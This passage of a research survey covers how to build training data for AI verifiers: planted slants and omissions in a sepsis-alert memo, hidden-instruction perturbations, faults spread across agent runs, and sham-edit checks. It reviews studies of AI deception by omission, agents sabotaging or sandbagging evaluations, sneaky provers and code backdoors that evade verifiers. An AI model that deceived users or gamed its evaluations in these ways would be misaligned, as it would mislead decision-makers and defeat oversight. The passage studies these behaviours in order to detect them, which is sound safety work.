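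About two thirds of the misleading previews lacked background or conditions, so they are mostly omissions and don't cover the full range of slants. Comparing impressions should also work for other kinds of slant, because it doesn't depend on how the writer misled the reader.

### Every summary selects something

A summary has to leave things out, put something first and give some points more space than others, so it might seem that every summary is slanted and that a verifier could object to any of them.

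*Frame In, Frame Out* gives this worry some support. Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems and had three GPT models vote on whether each was framed. One human-written summary lists the unusual meats that a study found in South African burgers and sausages. A system's summary of the same article describes a "growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals", which is more dramatic and less informative. As a check, an expert labeled 320 summaries and agreed fairly well with the models (kappa 0.616). The researchers used these labels to correct the overall rates.

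Larger models, such as GPT-4, often framed their summaries more than people did, although the systems tested are now old. Human-written summaries were also framed, in about 53% of cases for political news and 31% for health and science. A verifier that treated framing as a flaw would therefore flag about half of the human-written political summaries. The builders of a training set also can't assume that a text written by a person is neutral enough to serve as the unflawed counterpart to a slanted one.

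The solution is to judge a summary by how well it answers a stated question for a stated reader, without requiring it to be neutral. The slanted memo fails because a manager deciding where to use the alert would answer differently after working through the records than after reading the memo. If the question were instead how many more cases the alert caught across both hospitals, for a line in an annual report, "40 more cases caught" would be a complete answer. Similarly, Giannouris and colleagues do not count persuasion as a failure if the writer presents the benefits and limitations faithfully. A memo could argue passionately for the alert at Hospital A and still be sound.

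Under this standard, some of the disagreement shifts to which reader to assume. One annotator of the Turkish preview took the soldiers to be part of the coup and so did not find the headline misleading. A perturber could also invent an unusual question that makes an innocent text look slanted. Builders can limit these problems by choosing the question and the reader before anyone writes the text, and by giving both to the verifier.

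The memo's author might still defend the phrase about Hospital B by arguing that 40 cases are few and a difference of eight could be partly chance. That is a fair point, and a sound memo could make it: "At Hospital B the alert caught 20 of 40 cases and the nurses caught 28, but the numbers are small." The manager can then decide how much weight to give the figures.

Sham edits for this kind of flaw should change the presentation without changing the answer. For example, the perturber could put Hospital B before Hospital A in the clean memo, or replace "83%" with "300 of 360". Without such edits in the training set, a verifier might learn to object whenever the good news comes first.

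## Changing the writer's hidden instructions instead of the finished text

Most of the slant in the goal-driven summaries in *JANUS* came from an instruction about what to promote, and nobody edited the summaries themselves. A perturber can plant other non-local flaws in the same way, by giving the writing model an altered task, goal or constraint and then showing the verifier the finished text alongside the original task. This is called *hidden-instruction perturbation* because the verifier never sees the alteration.

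The managers of the two hospitals want to know where to use the sepsis alert. Suppose the perturber tells the memo's writer to answer a different question, whether the alert catches more cases than the nurses overall. It does, by 320 to 280, and a competent writer will build the whole memo around that answer, so the title, the table, the discussion of costs and the advice to adopt the alert will all fit together. The perturber doesn't have to delete Hospital B's results, because the writer has little reason to include them. But the managers will take the memo as advice to use the alert everywhere, and the hospitals will catch 320 cases when they could have caught 328.

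### Three ways to alter the instructions

The mildest alteration is to drop a requirement. If the original instructions say "compare the two methods at each hospital", the perturber removes that line. Real omissions often start this way, when someone forgets to ask for something in the brief. But a good writer may make the comparison anyway, so this alteration doesn't always produce an omission.

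The perturber can also substitute a closely related task, such as the question about overall performance. The writer then does honest work on the wrong task, so the text should show no sign of sabotage.

Or the perturber can give the writer an aim that conflicts with the user's, for instance by telling the writer that it works for the company selling the alert and needs both hospitals to sign. This pushes hardest towards a harmful memo, but the writer chooses how to produce it. It might omit Hospital B, play it down or lie about it, so the perturber can't fill in much of the answer key in advance.

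### Good answers to the wrong question

Substituting a task is the best documented of these methods. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used it to build LLMBar, a test of whether a model can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. For many of the instructions, they searched the same dataset for a neighbor:

I′ = the instruction most similar to I, among those whose similarity to I is below ε

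The limit ε excludes instructions nearly identical to I, because a good answer to one of them could also be a good answer to I. A weak model answered I, while a stronger model or a person answered I′, so the wrong answer often read better. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 picked the right answer in 64.2% of these pairs, compared with 93.5% of pairs adapted from existing preference data. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the team had discarded candidate pairs that most of its ChatGPT-based judges got right.

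Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or wrong. Most of the results were either correct or obviously incorrect.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used modified instructions to produce training data. A model answers a user's instruction, then writes a related but different instruction and answers that as well as it can. The second answer serves as the worse answer to the original instruction. One round of training on such pairs raised a judge's score on RewardBench, a test for models that judge answers, from 75.4 to 83.8. Pairs made by asking directly for a bad answer raised it only to 80.7.

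The team dropped a pair if none of the judge's 15 attempts at it matched the label, but did not separately check that each second answer really was worse. This filter presumably removes some wrong labels, but it also removes the flaws that the judge can't detect yet, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

These substitutions may now be too easy to spot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) groups one proper answer with three answers to rewritten questions. In one example, the user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its effects on postwar relations, the environment and public opinion. The best reward model (a model that scores answers during training) chose correctly 98.4% of the time. The substitution in the sepsis memo should be harder to notice because the topic and the data stay the same, and "the alert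 beats the nurses" sounds like a reply to "where should we use the alert?"

### How the method compares with editing

| | Editing a finished text | Altering the writer's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the flaw | The perturber must adjust everything that no longer fits. | The writer builds the whole text around the flaw. |
| Precision of the key | The perturber knows which words it changed. | Someone must work out from the text what went wrong. |
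| Whether the flaw was made | A comparison of the two versions shows the edit, though not that it does harm. | The writer may have produced a sound text. |
| Similarity to natural errors | It depends on how well the perturber plans the edit. | It can be high if the instruction resembles a real misunderstanding or incentive. |
| Cost | Each edit takes several steps of mapping, cutting and checking. | Generation is cheap, but many texts are unusable and each of the others needs its own key. |

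Changing the instructions makes the text considerably more coherent when the flaw is an omission. Fox and colleagues' deletions often left a trace of the deleted fact or read unnaturally, which is less likely when the writer has worked on the wrong question from the start. But the verifier then needs the screening records to find the flaw, as it does with a complete deletion.

The main drawback of this method is that it doesn't produce a clean twin, a memo that is identical except for the flaw. Two memos written separately differ in hundreds of ways, including style, and a verifier could learn to recognize any of those differences instead of the flaw. One remedy is to make the twin afterwards by repairing the flawed memo. Here, the repair would put each hospital's results beside the totals and limit the recommendation to Hospital A. If a reader of the repaired memo then makes the right decision,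 that is also evidence that the answer key is correct.

### Recovering the answer key

The key should describe what is wrong on the page. Here, the memo relies on combined totals to recommend the alert without naming a hospital, although the alert catches eight fewer cases than the nurses at Hospital B. The hidden instruction makes a poor key because it explains how the flaw arose ("the writer answered a different question"), which the verifier has no way of knowing.

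The perturber first writes down the target decision and the expected wrong conclusion. The writer then produces several memos under the original instructions and several under the altered ones, with the same records, model and settings. One memo of each kind isn't enough, because a model's answers vary even under the same instructions, as the AI reviews did in Dycke and Gurevych's experiments. If two out of five memos written under the original instructions also leave out Hospital B, the altered instruction may not have caused the omission.

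Next, a model or person who doesn't know which instructions produced which memo should list every difference in content and advice, because the altered instruction may have caused faults besides the intended one. Finally, the pair has to pass the same reader test used for a slanted memo and its clean version.

The table below shows what might happen to 100 memos written to answer the question about overall performance. All the numbers are invented.

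| Stage | Memos left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 100 | |
| The writer complies | 82 | The writer refuses or queries the task in 3 cases. In 15, it sees the difference between the hospitals in the records and recommends the alert for Hospital A only. |
| The flaw is consequential | 55 | 27 memos answer the overall question but also show each hospital's results, so the reader still decides correctly. |
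| The memo survives the other checks | 38 | 10 contain unplanned faults, such as a wrong total. 7 overact and claim that the alert won at both hospitals. |

Each usable memo takes about 2.6 generations, not counting the ordinary memos and the checks. Skipping the checks would affect the accuracy of the labels more than the compute used. If the builders labeled as flawed every memo written under the altered instruction, 42 memos that lead to the right decision (15 + 27) would be mislabeled, and a verifier that correctly passed them would lose reward.

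The share of usable examples depends on the task. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) asked models for a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question. They sampled answers and kept those that a judge model confirmed, which gave a pair for about 90% of the questions. The judge could check each answer against a sensitive fact stated in the prompt. Malik and colleagues mixed ordinary answers to factual questions with answers from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. They discarded around 30% of the items because two judge models disagreed about which answer was accurate.

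#### When the writer doesn't do as intended

Refusals are probably most common when the instruction openly conflicts with the user's interests. A writer might refuse to mislead a hospital's management but agree to compare two totals. Substituting a task should also reduce overacting, because the writer is trying to write a good memo. Dropping a requirement seems most likely to have no effect, so it may need the most generations.

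Unplanned faults are harder to prevent, and they can affect the sound version too. In one pair from Hollinsworth and colleagues, an AI system reports on a security breach in a diplomatic convoy. The truthful and deceptive reports give different dates and places for the same breach, so these details must be invented in at least one of them. The truthful report also blames a distracted driver, although the vehicle is autonomous. A verifier trained on this pair could correctly object to the truthful report. Someone therefore has to check both versions sentence by sentence against the records, as with slanted summaries. Rewarding the perturber for instructions that produce usable flaws might raise the yield, but that requires training the perturber.

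Filtering also changes which flaws remain. In the invented example, the filter keeps a memo only if the writer happened to leave out the results for each hospital. The 38 remaining memos may therefore be more alike than the original 100, and the builders should vary the records and questions to compensate.

### Bugs that nobody asked for

*BugPilot* collects bugs that a coding agent introduces by accident during an ordinary task. The agent has to invent a new feature and add it to an existing program, with related changes in at least two files, and must not break anything that already works. If one of the program's tests fails afterwards, the result counts as a bug. For comparison, *BugPilot* also prompts the same agent to plant a subtle bug that can't be found reliably by reading the code.

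Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones, and GPT-5 fixed 53.4% and 67.8%. GPT-4o fixed more of the accidental bugs (18.5%) than the deliberate ones (13.4%), although the paper reporting these figures describes the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models it tested.

The accidental bugs came from changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones. That overstates how widely the damage spread, because about half of those files were new and about half of the added lines were documentation.

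The researchers then took a 32-billion-parameter model that had already trained on other bugs and trained it further on about 1,200 successful repairs of each kind. Its success rate on 500 real bugs rose from 49.9% to 51.9% with the accidental bugs and did not change with the deliberate ones. The gain is small, and the same kind of training on accidental bugs did not help a 14-billion-parameter model. The experiment trained models to repair code, which is a different skill from noticing that something is wrong.

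The comparison may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. Most of the deliberate bugs involved corrupted program state or data shared by mistake, which are exactly the kinds suggested in the prompt that requested them. A prompt with more varied suggestions might have done better.

A failing test doesn't always mean that the agent did damage, either. In one of the paper's examples, the test fails because a change has improved the color contrast of some text, and the error message contains congratulations for the programmer. Prose has no such tests, so accidental flaws in memos would need the full comparison of outputs and readers' decisions. The supply of accidental flaws may also shrink, and the researchers acknowledge that the method will become less effective if the agent stops making mistakes.

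### From instructed to uninstructed flaws

A verifier trained on flaws produced by hidden instructions will eventually have to find flaws that nobody requested. Most of the evidence on whether the training carries over comes from *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect whether it is lying. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for probes are pairs in which a model produces the same statement, once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one.

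Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes carried over poorly to deception that the model had not been told to commit. They applied the probes to invented scenarios in which an AI assistant knows a damaging fact that the user should hear. Paired discrimination was between 0.90 and 1.00 when a prompt had told the model to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model had deceived without being told to. At the threshold in use, the probes flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

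The probes missed lies that mislead by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail, so these lies are close to the non-local flaws a verifier needs to find. But some may hardly be lies, since in one pair both answers tell a religious leader, in nearly the same words, that explosives had passed through a checkpoint undetected. The researchers therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the probes are broken.

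*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better transfer on a simpler question. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive. Probes trained on instructed deception separated honest from deceptive answers in the incentive scenarios with 89.3% accuracy at best, compared with 93.4% for probes trained on incentive scenarios. Probes trained on incentive scenarios reached 98.0% when tested on instructed deception.

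The difference was much larger when the probe also had to name the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly labeled 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the uninstructed omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for probes trained on uninstructed examples. This suggests that a verifier's detection rate could stay high while its explanations get worse, which would matter because a grader compares the explanation with the answer key. Luikham tested only one model and used another model to label the uninstructed answers. He had planned to study distortion too, but had trouble getting the model to distort facts without an instruction, so the results don't cover slanting.

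It is unclear how much of this applies to verifiers that read text, because a probe may respond to traces of the instruction inside the model that a verifier never sees. But some evidence from text points the same way. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with factual errors that models made naturally than with errors that models made on request. These experiments compare natural errors with deception or mistakes made on request. An honest answer to a substituted question might be closer to a natural error, but the experiments do not test that.

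Natural errors can be worse training data than synthetic ones because they have to be labeled. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trains critics to judge the actions of agents that operate graphical interfaces. A critic trained on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 synthetic errors clearly outperformed one trained on the same number of correct actions and 50,000 errors that a GPT model had labeled. The critic trained on GPT-labeled errors did worse than the untrained baseline, apparently because many of the labels were wrong.

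It is also not enough for planted errors to resemble natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the injected errors covered nearly all the mistakes a model made in multiplication, but training on them did not teach models to correct themselves.

It therefore makes sense to test on both kinds of flaw and report the results separately. This can be done for AI agents with the MALT dataset from METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems. It contains natural and prompted examples of agents undermining their own evaluations, for example by exploiting the scoring or deliberately underperforming, along with harmless runs as controls. For the sepsis memo, a small natural test set could consist of any ordinary memos generated while recovering the key that left out Hospital B, since they did so without an altered instruction.

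## Spreading a fault over an agent's run

So far the verifier has received a finished document, sometimes with its sources. When an AI agent does the work, there is also a record of its run, which contains its actions and their results. A fault can begin in one action, carry over through a file or notes, and do harm many actions later, even though each step looks reasonable.

Suppose an agent gets the two hospitals' screening files, and the managers ask it where to use the sepsis alert. The agent reaches a recommendation in eight steps, and the fault is spread over three of them.

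| Step | What the agent does | Why it looks defensible | Part in the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Merges the two files into one table without the column that names the hospital | The files have the same layout, and all 400 cases are there. | The fault begins. |
| 5 | Reports that the alert caught 80% of cases and the nurses 70% | Both figures are correct. | The fault passes on. |
| 8 | Recommends the alert for both hospitals | It follows from the figures in step 5. | The fault takes effect. |

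Anyone with only the merged table would probably make the same recommendation. To do better, the agent would have to reopen the original files, and its notes give it no reason to.

This also happens without a perturber. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which several agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. At step 2, one of them fetched a file with the wrong date, but the evidence of this mistake appeared only at step 11. A small model that reviewed the run blamed a coding error at step 6.

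Faults carried in files can do a lot of damage to later work. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they started from the program as the earlier repairs had left it.

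AI control research, which studies how to supervise agents that may be working against their overseers, also tests oversight with deliberate sabotage, including sabotage spread over several steps.

### A label for the run and a role for each step

Labeling each step right or wrong, as in the mathematics game described earlier, doesn't work here. If the builders of a training set labeled step 5 as wrong, the verifier would learn to reject correct arithmetic. If they labeled only step 2, it might learn to object whenever an agent drops a column, even when dropping it is harmless because the managers only want a combined total.

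It seems better to label the whole run "flawed" and have the answer key record where the fault began, how it spread and where it took effect. The key still needs the evidence (the original files) and the smallest repair (keeping the hospital column, then redoing everything that depends on it).

Most research on agent failures instead tries to identify a single step, and which step that is depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest action whose correction would turn failure into success, which in the sepsis run is step 2. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still changes the outcome. That would be step 8 if the agent would sometimes reopen the original files on a second attempt at that step. A verifier shouldn't lose marks for using a different definition from the answer key's, and recording all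 three roles in the key prevents that.

### Planting a fault in a successful run

A perturber can edit the record of a finished run, or it can change one action and let the agent continue from there. Editing takes little compute and keeps the altered run nearly identical to the original, but the perturber has to work out every consequence itself. If it removes the hospital column at step 2 and changes nothing else, step 5 will still report results for each hospital from a table that no longer has that column.

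When the agent continues the run on its own after a fault is planted, its later steps are consistent with the fault. But the original run is no longer a true clean twin, because the two runs may differ in more than the fault. The same problem arises when a perturber changes a writer's hidden instructions.

AutoInject, an early tool from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), by default corrupts a fifth of the lines in every message from a chosen agent. This controls the error rate precisely, but it mostly produces separate local errors rather than one fault spread over the run.

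*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made 9,533 faulty runs from successful ones. The successful runs came from six multi-agent systems working on six sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and science. A language model interfered with one or more agents by altering what an agent read or replacing what it wrote. The researchers kept only the runs that then failed. Each label names the faulty agents and their types of error, such as withholding information from another agent, but not the step where the error occurred.

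Training a 14-billion-parameter model on these runs raised its F1 score on similar runs from 35.8% to 76.5% for naming the faulty agents, and from 5.5% to 16.6% for naming both agent and error type. (F1 penalizes both missed and false accusations.) On Who&When, a separate set of human-annotated failures, the same two scores rose only from 49.9% to 51.1% and from 0% to 4.0%. Further training kept improving results on the synthetic runs but made them worse on Who&When, apparently because the model was learning the style of the synthetic data.

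Zhang and colleagues label the step as well. They corrupt one action in a successful run, let the agents continue, and keep the run if it fails. They also work through naturally failed runs from the beginning, correcting one action at a time until a correction makes the run succeed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them identified the right step in 20.7% of the failures in one part of Who&When and 37.3% in the other, without seeing the correct answers to the tasks. Before training, it scored 3.5% and 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger but now old model, scored 19.0% and 38.8%.

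The reward in that training gives partial credit for naming a nearby step, which makes sense for a local error but works less well for a spread fault. In the sepsis run, a verifier that named step 3 would get more credit than one that named step 5, although step 3 played no part in the fault and step 5 passed it on. Giving partial credit for any step that has a role in the answer key would be fairer.

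Another problem is that the steps before the injected error can change if the researchers regenerate the whole run. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, this criticism of both *Aegis* and *AgenTracer* comes from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, though without a figure for how often the steps change. Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels and is meant to keep the steps before the error exactly as they were. It does so partly by reusing saved results from the agents' tools, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

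Kong et al. and Zhang et al. both discard runs that succeed despite an injected fault, but these runs seem worth keeping. For example, the agent might notice at step 5 that it can't separate the hospitals, reopen the files and recommend the alert for Hospital A only. The slip at step 2 would then have done no lasting harm, so a verifier should learn to pass such runs.

### Violations at four levels of complexity

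Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, tested whether faults that are more complicated to build are also harder to detect. They began with records of GPT-5 carrying out 30 tasks for a simulated customer, such as ordering food and booking travel. The records contained 164 tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software. GPT-4.1 then added violations of the tasks' constraints at four levels. Level 1 changed only the details of a call, such as a quantity. Level 2 also changed the content, so that the agent's explanation no longer matched its action. Level 3 used earlier context, and level 4 built up the violation over several rounds of the conversation.

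GPT-5 checked 376 attempts and confirmed a violation in 348 (93%), with almost equal numbers at each level. Detection did not get steadily harder from level 1 to level 4. A simple violation of the budget could be harder to spot than one built up over several rounds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that elaborate deceptions leave more traces. If so, adding steps to a fault does not necessarily make it harder to detect, and builders should measure the difficulty of each kind of fault directly.

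All 348 records in the test contain a violation, so it can't measure false alarms, and no person checked the injected violations. The paper's main text also describes the four levels differently from its appendix. It presents them as types of deception, from failing to report an error to constructing a false chain of reasoning. This makes it unclear how far the explanation about traces applies to the injected violations.

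For another experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the 164 calls in the original records and found violations in 46 of them (28%), affecting 16 of the 30 tasks. So some of the violations that GPT-5 confirmed may have been there before GPT-4.1 changed anything. Anyone using this method should first check the original run for violations, then confirm that the checker found the planted one.

### Counterfactual replay

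A reviewer who reads a failed run can say which step looks responsible, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished record can't show whether a step caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. *Counterfactual replay* tests whether changing the step would have helped, by restoring the agent's files and history to the moment before it, changing it, and letting the same agent continue to the end.

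The agent might succeed on a second attempt anyway, so the test needs a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, repeat the agent's original action from the same point and subtract its success rate:

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after repeating the original action

For the sepsis run, one would restore the files to their state before step 2, keep the hospital column in the merge, and let the agent finish five times. Suppose four of the five memos recommend the alert for Hospital A only, compared with one of five when the agent repeats the faulty merge. The causal repair is then 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

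Canale and Soulis applied this to 62 failed runs by small models in a simulated back office of an online shop. The runs averaged 66 steps. Thirteen models read each run, were told it had failed, and proposed one replacement action. Grok 4.7 did best, at +51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

The control mattered a great deal, because repeating the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had selected runs that failed consistently. Zhang and colleagues rerun each corrected step once, with no such control. If an agent had a 5% chance of succeeding on any fresh attempt, at least one of 20 useless corrections would appear to work about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

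A successful correction also doesn't show where the fault began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or making it issue the right amount at step 40 would fix the outcome. Replay can therefore confirm that a planted fault matters, but the perturber has to record where it began.

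The earlier state is hard to restore completely. In the sepsis run, if the agent's history is corrected but the merged file still lacks the hospital column, the agent will read a file that contradicts its history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a less obvious problem when they saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and including it removed the differences.

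That experiment used a fixed program instead of an agent, and the program's final grade never changed, so it isn't known how much such differences would affect a real agent. It is still worth comparing a restored run with the original as well as with other restored copies.

#### When a run contains two faults

Correcting one step at a time can mislead when a run has two faults. Suppose step 2 drops the hospital column, and step 6, a review that should compare the merged table with the original files, only counts the cases. The memo is wrong only because both steps are faulty, since a proper merge would have kept the column and a proper review would have caught its loss.

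Suppose instead that the plan doesn't include the review, but at step 4 the agent wrongly notes that the managers want the same policy at both hospitals. Either fault alone is now enough to make the agent recommend the alert at both. If the hospital column is missing, the agent sees only the totals, which favor the alert. If the column is there but the note is wrong, the agent still has to choose one policy for both hospitals, and the alert comes out ahead, 320 cases to 280.

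| What the replay corrects | Both faults necessary | Either fault sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | Wrong memo | Wrong memo |
| Only step 2 | Right memo | Wrong memo |
| Only the other fault | Right memo | Wrong memo |
| Both faults | Right memo | Right memo |

If the memo goes wrong only when both faults are present, correcting either one fixes it, so each seems fully responsible. But if either fault is enough to make the memo wrong by itself, it stays wrong when only one is corrected, and each seems harmless.

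Shah handles two necessary faults with the *Shapley value*, which averages the difference a step makes over every combination of the other steps. In a simulation, two such faults received 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame, close to an even split. But the same calculation would also give half the blame to each of two sufficient faults, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The answer key should therefore record all four outcomes in the table.

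Canale and Soulis found five runs that no model could repair with a single action, and they note that some failures combine several independent mistakes. Some of the five may contain multiple faults that would each make the run fail on its own, although the models may just have missed the right correction. If the builders plant two such faults, the smallest repair has to correct both. A verifier that names only one has still found a real fault and should get partial credit.

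### What a step checker and a run checker need

A verifier that checks one step at a time needs context from outside that step. At step 2 of the sepsis run, it needs the managers' question and how later steps will use the merged table, so that it can check whether the table still allows an answer for each hospital. At steps 5 and 8, it would also need information about what the merge left out, because the arithmetic and the recommendation are both sound given the table.

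A verifier that checks the whole run can work backwards from the recommendation. It needs the question, the original files, the merged table, the agent's notes, and a record of which file each figure came from. Ordinary logs may not include that record. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) notes that they often contain the messages between agents without showing how information passed from one to another, and argues for building in traceability during the run.

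The verifier also has to combine facts from different steps. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a customer wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight that arrives on March 16 and a hotel from March 15. Each booking is valid and the total is $750, so the verifier can find the mistake only by comparing the two dates. In their system, a language model extracts simple facts such as the dates, and a logic program checks them against the customer's rules. On all three of their benchmarks, this worked better than an ordinary model judge that received the run as structured data.

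For the sepsis run, the rule might be that the evidence must distinguish between hospitals if the answer can differ between them. Someone still has to think of that rule, and Zhou and colleagues say that most of their remaining errors came from turning requests into rules and extracting the facts.

A verifier can also watch the run as it happens, when there is still time to prevent harm. Canale and Soulis tested this by asking models to approve or replace each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate of the failing runs by 30.6 points this way, compared with 45.2 when it read the same runs afterwards. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference. In the sepsis run, the only irreversible action might be sending the memo, so a supervisor that steps in only then would still have to trace the fault back from step 8 to step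 2.

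## Checking that the verifier cannot win by surface signs

A verifier that flags the sepsis run may have traced the fault to the missing hospital column, or it may only have noticed that the agent's notes change style after step 2, where the perturber intervened. If the grade depends only on the verdict, the verifier earns the same reward either way. But a verifier that relies on the change of style will miss the faults in ordinary work, which carries no marks of tampering.

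Finished texts can carry such marks too. Suppose a perturber deletes the sentence about Hospital B from the sepsis memo, but the next sentence still begins "At Hospital A, by contrast". The verifier can learn to flag memos that draw a contrast with something they never mention. An analyst who forgot Hospital B would not have written "by contrast", so the verifier would pass that analyst's memo. Making the verifier explain the flaw helps, but it can also use the stray phrase to work out where to look and roughly what is missing.

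Some signs of tampering are obvious in a single text. In an example from *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), an automatic edit to the number 5 × 10⁻⁶ produced "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". Other signs appear only across many texts. McAleese and colleagues report that in CriticGPT's training data, answers with planted bugs averaged 396 tokens and unmodified answers averaged 313. The two sets contained different answers, so the tampering may not have caused the gap, but a critic could still have learned to distrust long answers. A model that checks one pair at a time for unnatural prose, as in *Tampered ML*'s last gate, is unlikely to detect such a difference.

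A verifier with internet access may not need surface signs to find a planted flaw. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which plants contradictions in research papers, acknowledges that a reviewing system could find the original manuscript online and compare it with the altered version.

### Classifiers that see only part of the input

The easiest check is to train a classifier to separate flawed texts from clean ones without giving it what it needs to find the flaw. For an omission, that means withholding the source. If a classifier that never sees the screening records can still pick out the memos with a fact removed, something in the text probably reveals the deletion. The builders then have to find out what it is, because some clues are legitimate. For example, a memo about two hospitals that gives only combined totals would make any careful reader suspicious.

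The method comes from earlier work on datasets that models could solve without doing the intended task. In one such dataset, FEVER, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. *FEVEROUS* (2021) reports that a classifier that read only FEVER's claims scored about 62%, compared with 33% for always giving the most common answer. On the newer dataset that *FEVEROUS* introduces, a similar classifier scored 58%, compared with 56% for always giving the most common answer.

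A dataset can contain trivial patterns even when a classifier that sees only part of the input scores poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with artificial datasets whose trivial patterns no classifier could detect from part of the input. It also reports such patterns in a real dataset, where the task is to decide how one sentence relates to another. A classifier that saw one sentence and a few trivial patterns from the other solved 15% of the examples previously considered hard.

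The classifier should also receive texts in the same form as the verifier does. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five public sets of labels with predictors that used only surface features. The sets looked sound when the predictors received one text at a time, but predictors that received both texts of a pair reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels.

In a related check on CriticGPT's data in 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained *discriminators*, models that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators struggled, and larger ones did steadily better. It is reassuring that the small ones struggled, since a small model could have learned a crude sign such as an odd comment. The larger ones saw the whole program and may have found the bug itself, so their success doesn't show whether the tampering left surface signs. In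 the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have relied entirely on whatever the discriminator used.

Some evidence suggests that easily separated examples make poor training data. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems and, in a "sneaky" role, convincing wrong ones, while a smaller verifier learned to tell them apart. By the end of the first round, a very small discriminator could identify the sneaky solutions almost perfectly (AUROC near 1), but in the last round it did no better than chance. Over these rounds, the model needed more and more training in its sneaky role to fool the verifier. Under another reward rule, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to separate and the verifier did not become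 steadily harder to fool. The two rules differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that separability was the cause.

In *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control* (2026), the model that writes the flawed version sees the sound one first and can copy its style, so the verifier can no longer tell them apart by style. A trained verifier with 0.5 billion parameters matched or beat an untrained one with 7 billion at detecting backdoors in code. A perturber that edits a finished text already has the sound version to copy from, but a writer working from altered instructions does not.

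### Sham edits

A classifier can show that a surface sign exists, but not that the verifier uses it. To test whether it does, the builders need sham edits that change the work without adding a flaw. If the verifier flags these, it is responding to the editing itself.

Suppose, with invented rates, that a verifier gives these results:

| Texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 10% |
| Sham-edited | 55% |
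| Flawed | 70% |

Without the middle row, the verifier seems to detect flaws well, since its flag rate is 60 points higher for flawed texts than for untouched ones (70 − 10). But harmless editing alone raises the rate by 45 points (55 − 10), so only the remaining 15 can be attributed to the flaw (70 − 55). With 100 texts in each group, the 95% margin of error on those 15 points is about ±13, so the true effect could be close to zero.

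The builders should fix the perturber's editing before they retrain the verifier. They can start by looking at the sham edits the verifier flags. If these are mostly deletions, the cutting step probably leaves a trace. They should then remake the flawed texts and put the clean texts through the same cutting and smoothing. They should also add sham-edited texts, labeled sound, to the training set, in about the same number as the flawed ones. They should probably train a fresh verifier, since the old one has learned the surface sign, and measure all three rates again with new sham edits. The rate for sham-edited texts should fall to about 10%. If the rate for flawed texts also falls to about 25%, the verifier has lost its shortcut but still can't find most of the flaws.

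This calculation assumes the sham edits are harmless, which is hard to guarantee. Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific claims with filler, and it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch of 46 padded sentences, 67.4% no longer made the same claim, according to most annotators. Three revisions of the prompt failed to stop this. Checking each sentence against a fixed list of such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed so often about padding that the team dropped it as a control.

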